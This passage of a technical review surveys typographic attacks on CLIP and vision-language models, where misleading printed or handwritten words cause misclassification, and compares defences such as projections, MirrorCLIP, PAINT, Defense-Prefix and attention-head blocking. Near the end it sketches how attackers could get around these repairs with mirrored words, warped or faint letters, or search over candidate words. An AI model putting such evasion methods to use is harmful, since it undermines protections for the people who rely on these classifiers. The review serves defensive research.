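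However, the evidence for CLIP is thin. The validation set has 50 pictures per class, so a gain of 12 points means six more cartons recognised. Li and colleagues repeated the test on ImageNetV2, which has only ten carton pictures. The two ViT-L/14 models showed no gain there, while ViT-H/14 recognised three more cartons and ViT-G/14 two more.

The watermark also doesn't seem to bias CLIP towards "carton" across all images. It raised the average probability of "carton" over all images by 7.56 percentage points in the ResNet-50, but by only 0.01 to 0.03 points in the four CLIP models. Most of the four-point fall in CLIP's overall accuracy must therefore have another cause, perhaps that the watermark covers part of the object.

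### A pattern or a word

At least one benchmark based on ImageNet, ImageNet-W, does examine text, but it tests something different from the apple labelled "iPod". The ResNet-50 learned from photographs and class labels, without captions, so it could not learn what the watermark means and learned the characters only as a texture that often appears with cartons.

Li and colleagues tried other watermarks on the ResNet-50:

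| Watermark | Script | Change, all classes | Change, cartons |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Shortcut", three times | Chinese | −26.6 | +40 |
| "One two three four five six" | Chinese | −6.1 | +22 |
| "Shortcut", twice | Korean | −12.3 | +34 |
| "Shortcut" | Japanese | −2.7 | +18 |
| "Shortcut" | Latin | −6.4 | +8 |
| "abcdefghijkl" | Latin | −5.5 | +4 |
| "Shortcut" | Arabic | −7.8 | +4 |

Watermarks with the same meaning raised carton accuracy by 4 to 40 points, while an English word and a row of letters had similar effects. The effect was largest for complex Chinese characters, which look most like the watermarks on the training images.

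When a model reads the words in an image, its answer changes with the word. Writing "pizza" on a photograph moves CLIP towards "pizza", and writing "iPod" moves it towards "iPod". A fixed pattern such as a watermark can only lead to the classes it accompanied in training, whereas a word the model understands can lead to any class with a name. One could fix reliance on the watermark by removing it from the carton pictures, but there is no single class to clean up when a model has learned to match thousands of words with captions.

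CLIP, too, probably responds to the watermark in ImageNet-W as a visual pattern rather than as a word. Goh and colleagues found no case in which their CLIP model connected a word in a non-Latin script with its meaning. Even if a model could read the Chinese watermark, its meaning, "shortcut", would give no reason to answer "carton". ImageNet-W can therefore miss reliance on the meaning of written words, which SCAM measures. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 lost 4.4 points on ImageNet-W and 59 on SCAM, although the tests also use different lists of classes.

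Researchers could separate the two effects in one test by putting several kinds of text on the same photographs: the object's name, the name of another class, scrambled letters, and a word in a script the model can't read. If only real class names change the answers, the model is reading. If every kind of text does, the text may be acting as a pattern or covering the object. Some recent tests include part of this design. SIGNPOST-Bench scores street scenes separately with suitable, unrelated and false text, and Teker and colleagues compared colour words with scrambled strings.

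### Text in ordinary ImageNet photographs

Standard test images do contain some text. The ViT-B attention head that attends most strongly to text also responds to watermarks and copyright notices in ordinary ImageNet photographs. *Dyslexify*, by Hufe and colleagues, tests whether this head's total attention to the patches is enough to distinguish ordinary pictures from copies with a printed label. In a random pair of one ordinary and one labelled picture, the labelled one has the higher value 88.7% of the time. Some of the mistakes are probably due to text already in the ordinary pictures.

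Hufe and colleagues did not count these pictures or measure how often the text in them changed the model's answer. Dreyer and colleagues found errors caused by text in ordinary ImageNet photographs, but text was the rarest of the four causes they identified.

Switching off the reading heads shows more clearly how little ordinary accuracy depends on them. In five models, this raised accuracy on images with printed labels by 17 to 22 percentage points but changed accuracy on ordinary pictures by less than one point. The small change is partly due to the method, because the search for heads stopped once ordinary accuracy had dropped by one point. Even so, it would be hard to tell the original models from the repaired ones by their ordinary scores alone.

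Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, found a case where text in ordinary photographs does influence CLIP. They used an existing extension of layer-wise relevance propagation that shows which regions make a model represent two images as similar. For two ImageNet photographs of garbage trucks, CLIP relied on a logo with text in the lower left corner. The encoders SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn from images without captions, relied on the trucks.

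To measure the consequences, Kauffmann and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to each encoder's output, using the eight ImageNet classes that are kinds of truck. They then inserted the logo into every test picture:

| Encoder | Original pictures | Logo on every picture |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ResNet-50) | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Ordinary supervised training | 83.8% | 83.2% |

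All four classifiers learned from the same photographs, so each had the same opportunity to learn any link between the logo and garbage trucks. Only the CLIP-based classifier lost more than a point of accuracy, presumably because CLIP's output represents text much more prominently. It also had the highest accuracy of the four on the original pictures, so the usual comparison would have favoured the model that depended most on the logo.

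The logo falls between the carton watermark and the "iPod" label. The simple classifier could have learned it as a pattern, but CLIP's training on captions made that pattern easy to use. Testing other words would show whether the logo's content matters, but Kauffmann and colleagues did not do this.

They also studied PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on medical images and their captions. They used its output to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays from two collections. The collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) contained only patients without the disease, while the one assembled on GitHub contained patients with and without it. The classifier's overall accuracy was 88.6%, with both classes weighted equally. It made no mistakes on the NIH images, but wrongly detected COVID-19 in 10 of the 25 GitHub images without it (40%).

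In this case, scoring groups separately revealed the problem even though the groups were based on image source, not on text. The analysis of image pairs showed that PubMedCLIP represented COVID-19 images as similar because of text-like annotations on them. This is good evidence that the annotations are linked to the errors, but X-rays from different hospitals also differ in other ways, so the annotations may not account for all ten.

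### Do repairs for other shortcuts help with text?

Researchers often judge a method for removing shortcuts by its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds or CelebA. A higher score shows that the model relies less on backgrounds or gender. The model could also rely less on written words if the method made it rely more on the object in general.

Experiments with two shortcuts at once give little reason to expect this. Li and colleagues built a second test set, UrbanCars, by pasting cars onto backgrounds and adding another object beside each one. The model has to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickup trucks. In the training images, the background and the added object each match the car 95% of the time. One method they tested was group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues had introduced with Waterbirds. It gives more weight in training to the groups with the highest loss,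 so it needs labels for the groups. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost when one of the cues was misleading:

| Labels given to group DRO | Misleading background | Misleading object |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | −15.3 | −11.2 |
| Background only | −4.2 | −26.9 |
| Added object only | −31.4 | −0.5 |
| Both | −10.9 | −3.6 |

When the method had labels for only one shortcut, the model relied more on the other, which Li and colleagues compare to Whac-A-Mole. Waterbirds may be less prone to this problem with text, because its training images have no deliberate link between birds and words that a model could rely on instead.

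A more direct test is whether training against backgrounds reduces reliance on the ImageNet watermark. Li and colleagues retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 with different kinds of altered pictures:

| Added training pictures | Loss from changed background | Change with watermark, all classes | Change with watermark, cartons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −5.2 | −25.4 | +30 |
| Objects on other backgrounds | −4.7 | −25.0 | +36 |
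| Altered textures | −5.7 | −25.9 | +36 |
| Random watermarks | −5.3 | −5.8 | +14 |

Li and colleagues conclude that changing the backgrounds increased reliance on the watermark, because the gain on cartons rose from 30 to 36 points. But that increase amounts to only three of the 50 carton pictures, and the loss over all classes became slightly smaller. The results are better evidence that changing the backgrounds left reliance on the watermark largely unchanged. Only training with watermarks substantially reduced the watermark's effect.

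Later methods do better on UrbanCars. In *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), worst-group accuracy was 20.0% with ordinary training and 94.1% with a version of the new method that uses a handmade list. That version also nearly closed the gaps for both cues. If the list names the cues to remove, written words would have to be on it. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) reports that its corrections worked slightly better for backgrounds than for the added objects. Neither result involves CLIP or text, but written words, like the added objects, usually occupy a small part of the picture, so they could also be harder to remove than backgrounds.

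Joseph and colleagues tested CLIP on Waterbirds, CelebA and typographic attacks, switching off different components for each. Their results show that one technique can be adapted to all three problems, but leave open whether switching off the components for backgrounds would also reduce the effect of a written word.

The geometry of CLIP's image vectors suggests when such a transfer could happen. Some methods find a direction *v*, of length 1, that represents an unwanted concept such as a water background, and remove it from the image vector *h*. If *u* is the direction that represents a written word, the strength of the word after the removal is

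$$
u\cdot h' = u\cdot h - (v\cdot h)(u\cdot v), \qquad h' = h - (v\cdot h)\,v
$$

When the two directions are at right angles, *u* · *v* is zero and removing the background does not change the word's strength. Otherwise, removing it can weaken or strengthen the word, depending on the signs of the two products.

*SwordBench* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of removal to compare methods for finding the directions. It covers CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, and its datasets include Waterbirds, CelebA and a version of ImageNet-W. One measure is how well a concept can still be detected after another has been removed, with higher values counted as better. A method that scores well on this measure should therefore leave written words detectable when it removes backgrounds. Another measure is whether the removal harms images that never contained the concept. Directions from a linear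 support vector machine, a standard classifier, separated the concepts best but still caused such harm, often more than directions from sparse autoencoders.

*SwordBench* covers both text and the older shortcuts, but it trains a small classifier on each encoder's output, so it doesn't test the direct match between a written word and a class description that zero-shot classification depends on. No published study appears to take a CLIP model repaired for Waterbirds or CelebA and measure its zero-shot accuracy on photographs with misleading words. The SCAM photographs are public, so such a study would mostly require running existing models on them, both with the words visible and with them covered.

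## Ways to make CLIP ignore written words, and what they cost

Filtering the training data requires training a new model, but most people use a CLIP model that someone else has trained, so researchers have looked for ways to repair existing models. The image vector of the apple labelled "iPod" holds information about both the fruit and the word. Some repairs remove the information about the word or keep it out of the vector. Others change the class descriptions so that they match the written word less closely.

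### Projecting out the spelling

Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) tested whether spelling occupies a separate part of CLIP's vectors in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*. They had some reason to expect this, because CLIP can read letters that have no meaning. When they drew made-up strings of letters as images, CLIP picked the right string out of 20,000 in about 62% of cases, though it had probably never seen these strings in training.

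They trained a matrix *W* that turns CLIP's vectors of 512 numbers into vectors of 256, for images and texts alike. The training data consisted of ImageNet photographs, copies with a random word or string printed on them, pictures of the word alone, and the class names and words as text. In simplified form, the loss is

$$
L = \sum_{\text{same object}} \ell(Wa, Wb) \;-\; \sum_{\text{same word}} \ell(Wa, Wb) \;+\; \gamma\,\lVert I - WW^{\top}\rVert
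$$

Here *a* and *b* are the CLIP vectors of a pair, and *ℓ* is the kind of contrastive loss used to train CLIP. The first sum pulls together the two vectors when the pair shares an object, such as a photograph with and without a printed word. The second pushes them apart when the pair shares only a written word. The last term keeps *W* close to an orthogonal projection, which discards some directions and leaves distances along the others unchanged. Without this term, ImageNet accuracy dropped to 12.9%.

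On 180 photographs of objects, most of them with misleading notes, the projection raised accuracy from 49.4% to 77.2%. But on ImageNet photographs without added words, accuracy fell from 56.7% to 50.4%, so the discarded directions also held information about objects.

### Comparing a picture with its mirror image

Flipping a picture from left to right leaves a dog recognizable but makes the word "cat" hard to read. In *CLIP in Mirror*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) used this difference to build MirrorCLIP, a fix that needs no training. It encodes each picture twice, once as it is and once flipped. Across ten datasets of ordinary pictures, the two vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.985. When the researchers printed a word on each picture, the average fell to 0.823.

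MirrorCLIP looks at each entry of the two vectors and checks whether flipping the picture changes its sign. If *v* is the original vector and *v*′ the flipped one, the new vector is

$$
v_{\text{visual}} = v' + m \odot v, \qquad m_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } v_i\,v'_i > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}
$$

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. About 7% of the entries changed sign in ordinary pictures and 24% in pictures with an added word. The method treats the entries that changed sign as belonging to the text and uses only their flipped values.

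The flipped vector alone works slightly better, averaging 56.0% accuracy on 13 sets of pictures with misleading words, compared with 54.4% for the full method. But an attacker could write the word backwards, so that flipping the picture makes it readable. Adding part of the original vector is meant to limit this risk. The method also fails on words that look much the same in a mirror, such as "mom".

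### Changing the weights or the class descriptions

An obvious repair is to train CLIP further on pictures with misleading words, but this can damage its other abilities. Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, proposed a compromise called PAINT, which also gave its name to their set of photographs. If *θ*₀ stands for the original weights and *θ*₁ for the weights after further training, PAINT uses a mixture of the two:

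$$
\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1
$$

The method raised accuracy by 15 to 60 percentage points on nine tasks that CLIP originally did badly on, while keeping ImageNet accuracy within one point of the original. It changes the image encoder, so anyone who has stored image vectors must compute them again.

Fuller descriptions such as "an apple with a note saying iPod" leave the encoder alone, but their author has to know the misleading word in advance. Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, found a way around this. They added an artificial word to CLIP's vocabulary and placed it before the class name, as in "a photo of a [prefix] dog". Training sets only the vector for this one word, and both of CLIP's encoders stay as they were. The loss has two parts:

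$$
L = -\log p_{\text{prefix}}(y \mid \bar{x}) + 3\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\Vert\, p_{\text{prefix}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)
$$

The first part rewards the right class *y* for a picture *x̄* with a misleading word on it. The second keeps the probabilities for the original picture *x* close to those that CLIP gives without the prefix, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. When Azuma and Matsui left out the second part, average accuracy on ordinary pictures was 55.4% instead of 60.9%.

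The prefix can help only because the image vector still holds information about the object. It changes the text vector for "mouse" so that it is closer to images of a mouse than to images of the written word. Since the prefix changes only the text descriptions, it also works with other systems that use CLIP's text encoder. When RegionCLIP, an object detector, was given the objects' locations in COCO pictures with misleading words, the prefix raised its detection score from 25.0 to 41.0. Without the misleading words, the score was 65.5.

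The table compares the four repairs on OpenAI's ViT-B/32. Each figure is an average over several test sets.

| Repair | Ordinary pictures (10 sets) | Printed words (10 sets) | Photographed notes (3 sets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 34.6% | 47.4% |
| Projection | 49.5% | 37.4% | 63.6% |
| PAINT | 59.6% | 49.9% | 55.0% |
| Defense-Prefix | 60.9% | 44.2% | 64.5% |
| MirrorCLIP | 62.0% | 50.1% | 68.7% |

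MirrorCLIP has the best average in every column and didn't lower accuracy on ordinary pictures. The projection lowered that accuracy the most, by 12 points. It did best on the photographs its developers had taken, reaching 77.8%.

PAINT and Defense-Prefix were both trained on printed words. PAINT did better on new printed words, while Defense-Prefix did better on photographed notes. Azuma and Matsui conclude that their prefix works better when the text's appearance changes. PAINT may have learned more about the particular fonts and outlines because it could change the whole image encoder.

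### Switching off components and heads

With a sparse autoencoder, one can rebuild a vector without the set *T* of components that respond to text. If *d*ₖ is the direction of component *k*, *z*ₖ its activation and *b* a constant, the result is

$$
h' = b + \sum_{k \notin T} z_k\,d_k
$$

Joseph and colleagues used this kind of suppression and report better protection against typographic attacks than any earlier method. Liu and colleagues say the results are similar to Defense-Prefix's, but they left the method out of their comparison because they could not get suitable code. It is therefore unclear how well it works compared with the other later repairs.

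*Dyslexify* instead blocks whole attention heads. It chooses them with a greedy search, considering one head at a time from the highest typographic attention score down and never revising a choice. It adds a head to the blocked set if blocking it reduces the effect of misleading words. The search stops when ten heads in a row fail this test, or when accuracy on ordinary pictures would fall by one percentage point.

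The 1% tolerance applies to all the blocked heads together. The search ends at the first useful head whose blocking would exceed it, even if blocking a later one would have done less harm. The limit holds only for the pictures used in the search. In ViT-L, accuracy fell by 1.7 points on pictures of aircraft and by 1.2 points on pictures of dishes.

Liu and colleagues replace the search with a threshold. They rank heads by the Clarity Score or the Text Attribution Score and select those that stand out from the rest of their layer. They then move all of each selected head's attention to the class token, so the head copies nothing from the patches. Selecting heads by the Clarity Score requires no class labels and no pictures with misleading words.

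Liu and colleagues' earlier method, from July 2026, raised ViT-H's accuracy on RTA-100 from 53.4% to 66.5% with only four attention heads, selected by a strict threshold. A looser threshold selected 15 heads and raised accuracy to 76.3%. Selecting 24 heads brought no further gain.

### Blocking a head only when it responds strongly

The methods so far block the selected heads for every picture, including those without any text. Liu and colleagues also built an adaptive version that checks how strongly each head responds. For head *h* and picture *x*, it computes the length of the vector that the head would add to the class token:

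$$
\varphi_h(x) = \Big\lVert W_h \sum_i a_i\,u_i \Big\rVert
$$

Here *a*ᵢ is the weight that the class token gives to position *i*, *u*ᵢ is the content the head would copy from there, and *W*ₕ is the head's output matrix. The researchers first measure the mean *μ*ₕ and standard deviation *σ*ₕ of this length on pictures without text. The method then blocks the head only if

$$
\frac{\varphi_h(x)-\mu_h}{\sigma_h} > \theta
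$$

They used pictures with misleading words to choose *θ* for each model from seven values between 0.25 and 3. A higher *θ* leaves more heads active.

### Results on five encoders

Liu and colleagues compared their methods with Defense-Prefix and Dyslexify on five OpenCLIP models, from ViT-B to ViT-bigG, all trained on LAION-2B. They used the three sets of photographs and also pictures to which an image editor had added a wrong class name as realistic text, such as a neon sign, a billboard or an engraved plate. The table gives the average over the five models.

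| Repair | Ordinary pictures | RTA-100 | Materzyńska and colleagues' set | PAINT photographs | Edited pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% | 71.4% |
| Clarity Score | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
| Text Attribution Score | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% | 76.7% |
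| Clarity Score, adaptive | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% | 74.8% |
| Text Attribution Score, adaptive | 81.2% | 69.4% | 73.0% | 70.5% | 76.2% |

All the methods improve accuracy on every set with misleading words, and none lowers average accuracy on ordinary pictures by more than about one percentage point. The methods of Liu and colleagues score highest on each of the four sets, but PAINT has only 110 photographs, so their small lead there doesn't mean much. Dyslexify also had less data here than in its original tests, where it averaged 68.5% on RTA-100 and 72.2% on PAINT.

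The comparison on Materzyńska and colleagues' set is slightly uneven. Judging by the percentages, the rows for Defense-Prefix and Dyslexify seem to include 20 photographs without a misleading word, which the other rows leave out. These photographs would raise the two methods' scores, so the other methods' real lead is probably larger. In the July paper by Liu and colleagues, where all the rows seem to use the same photographs, Defense-Prefix scored 67.8%, Dyslexify 67.6% and the method based on text attribution 78.7%.

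The adaptive version is most useful where blocking a fixed selection of heads substantially lowers scores on ordinary pictures. In ViT-bigG, blocking the heads with low Clarity Scores lowered scores on ordinary pictures by 3.3 points, and the adaptive version reduced this loss to 0.4. Blocking heads chosen by text attribution did little harm on ordinary pictures, so the adaptive version gained only 0.1 points there, and it lost between 0.5 and 2.8 points on the sets with misleading words.

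Averages over five models also hide changes in the order. *Dyslexify* compares two of the repairs on ViT-L alone:

| Repair of ViT-L | RTA-100 | Materzyńska and colleagues' set | PAINT photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 50.6% | 61.8% |
| Defense-Prefix | 62.2% | 82.8% | 71.8% |
| Dyslexify | 71.0% | 60.6% | 76.4% |

Defense-Prefix is 22 points better on one set and worse on the other two. The set from Materzyńska and colleagues has only eight attack words, each on about 20 photographs, so a method that handles one word badly can lose 11 points. RTA-100 has 100 attack words, so it is a better basis for choosing between methods.

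### Blurring the text instead

Users can also remove the words before CLIP receives the picture. Hufe and colleagues tested this after a reviewer suggested it. A text-detection program marked the areas with writing, and they blurred those areas heavily. The table shows the results on the 100-class subset of ImageNet, with and without a printed wrong class name:

| Model | No added word | Misleading word | Misleading word, Dyslexify | Misleading word, blurred |
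|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 74.4% | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% |
| ViT-L | 79.8% | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% |
| ViT-H | 83.7% | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% |
| ViT-g | 83.2% | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 85.1% | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% |

The share of the lost accuracy that a repair recovers is

$$
R = \frac{A_{\text{repaired}} - A_{\text{attacked}}}{A_{\text{ordinary}} - A_{\text{attacked}}}
$$

Dyslexify recovered 60 to 73%, and blurring 79 to 90%. Using both was no better than blurring alone. Blurring changed accuracy on ordinary pictures by no more than 0.3 points.

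Hufe and colleagues point out that the detection program has to run on every picture, while Dyslexify changes the model once and adds no further work. Blurring also doesn't show how CLIP reads. It still produced more correct answers in this test, but the words were in standard fonts, which a detection program finds easily. Handwriting on a crumpled note could be harder to detect.

### Misleading words on pictures of skin lesions

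Hufe and colleagues also tested WhyLesionCLIP, a medical model that other researchers had built from an OpenCLIP ViT-L to classify pictures of skin lesions. A misleading word could make it label a malignant lesion as benign. Hufe's team added written labels to pictures from four collections and used one of them, ISIC2019, to choose which attention heads to block.

| Collection | No added word | Misleading word | Misleading word, Dyslexify |
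|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 | 77.8% | 55.2% | 70.9% |
| Melanoma | 84.1% | 62.1% | 81.4% |
| BCN20k | 32.0% | 19.7% | 26.5% |
| HAM10k | 35.7% | 19.5% | 24.4% |

On the Melanoma collection, adding words to the pictures lowered accuracy by 22 points, and Dyslexify recovered 19 of them. On HAM10k, it recovered 5 of the 16 points lost. Accuracy on pictures without added words rose on three of the four collections, by as much as 4.5 points on HAM10k, and fell by 0.3 points on ISIC2019.

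The experiment shows that written words can still mislead a CLIP model after it has been adapted to medicine. It doesn't show how often misleading words occur in clinical pictures, because the researchers added all of them digitally. Even with Dyslexify, the model's accuracy on BCN20k and HAM10k is far too low for diagnosis.

### Questions about pictures with misleading words

Protecting a large vision-language model is harder because many of these models also use the patch vectors, which still contain information about the text. In July 2026, Liu and colleagues switched off their selected heads at every position and tested such models on RIO-Bench ("Read or Ignore"). This is a set of multiple-choice questions that the model must answer from the objects, ignoring added words.

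The last two columns below are averages over the easy, medium and hard questions. The second column comes from the same group's November paper, which used the same benchmark without misleading words.

| Model | No misleading word | Misleading word | Misleading word, heads blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 94.9% | 70.1% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 83.7% | 65.0% | 66.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 93.7% | 44.4% | 46.1% |
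| Gemma 3 12B | 94.6% | 48.2% | 49.8% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 95.3% | 58.2% | 58.5% |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 92.0% | 53.1% | 53.1% |

The July paper calls the gains substantial, but the best of them recovers only about 6% of the lost accuracy. The November paper calls them modest. It also reports a control on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, in which the researchers blocked the same number of randomly chosen heads in each layer. On the easy questions, accuracy was 50.7% with no heads blocked, 51.7% with the selected heads blocked and 51.8% with the random ones blocked. Blocking the selected heads worked better than blocking random ones only on the hard questions, where accuracy was 46.9% compared with 46.0%. Much of the small gain may therefore have little to do with reading.

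The adaptive version did no better overall than the fixed version. On Gemma it answered slightly more questions correctly, but the difference could be due to chance. On Qwen it did slightly worse, and on InternVL neither version had any effect.

A likely reason is that a patch showing part of a word contains its strokes from the start, without needing an attention head to receive them, so blocking a few late heads doesn't remove them. In zero-shot classification, information about the word has to move from the patches to the class token, so blocking the heads that move it is much more effective.

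### What happens to reading

Blocking reading heads also makes CLIP worse at tasks that depend on words. In *Dyslexify*'s reading test, which uses photographs of single words, accuracy fell by 8 to 30 points. ViT-L dropped from 65.8% to 35.5% with a short list of possible answers and from 35.8% to 15.3% with a longer one. Hufe and colleagues advise against using the modified models where reading is useful. A shop that uses CLIP to search for books by their covers, for example, relies heavily on its ability to read the titles.

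The projection removes almost all of CLIP's ability to read. In Materzyńska and colleagues' tests, the original model matched a picture of a real word to the right text 76.3% of the time, compared with 1.4% for the projected vectors. But users can also keep the original vectors for tasks that involve reading.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces CLIP's ability to read, but they have not measured by how much. The adaptive version probably has the same problem, because it compares a head's response to an image with its response to pictures without text. It will therefore tend to block the head on a book cover just as it does on a mislabelled apple. It protects pictures that contain no writing, where the ability to read is of no use.

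Defense-Prefix avoids this loss because the user can leave the prefix out. The image vectors are the same either way. MirrorCLIP can produce a second vector that emphasises the text:

$$
v_{\text{text}} = (1-m)\odot v + m\odot (v - v')
$$

This vector keeps the entries that changed sign and, for the other entries, only the difference caused by flipping. Using it raised accuracy at naming the written word from 39.3% to 74.0%, averaged over six sets. The user still has to decide which vector to use for a given question.

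Another approach is to give the image encoder a task along with the picture. In *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026), the task is a written instruction, and the encoder's output can represent either the object or the text. On ImageNet pictures with misleading words, ordinary models reached 48.3%, and instructing the encoder to ignore the text improved on this. Menon and colleagues similarly trained vectors to favour objects or text, but with a fixed choice of tasks. Both methods need the task before the encoder processes the picture, so a stored image vector can be used only for the task it was made for.

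### Errors that remain

Even the best repairs leave many errors on photographs with misleading notes. The July paper by Liu and colleagues reports how often a model still names the written word. On RTA-100, their method lowered this rate from 45.8% to 23.4% in ViT-g and raised correct answers from 50.3% to 68.8%. About three quarters of the remaining wrong answers were still the written word. In ViT-B, the rate fell from 30.8% to 12.6%, and most of the remaining errors were other wrong answers. Some of those could come from objects that are hard to recognise even without a note.

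The test sets also cover a narrow range of attacks. All three sets of photographs use notes or tags with a single wrong name, and the artificial sets mostly use standard fonts. Liu and colleagues' edited pictures add variety, but an image editor made all of them. None of the comparisons tests logos without text or uses SCAM, which has more objects and attack words than the other photographic sets.

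An attacker who knows about a repair could also look for words that get past it. Liu and colleagues say that strongly warped letters, very faint letters, and attacks that work through heads they did not select might get around their method. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe and colleagues write that they could not test such adaptive attacks because one can't use gradients to optimise written text against the defence. But an attacker could search for words that fool a repaired model without gradients, much as Qraitem and colleagues found effective logos and misspelled words by trying thousands of candidates on a model and keeping those that worked.
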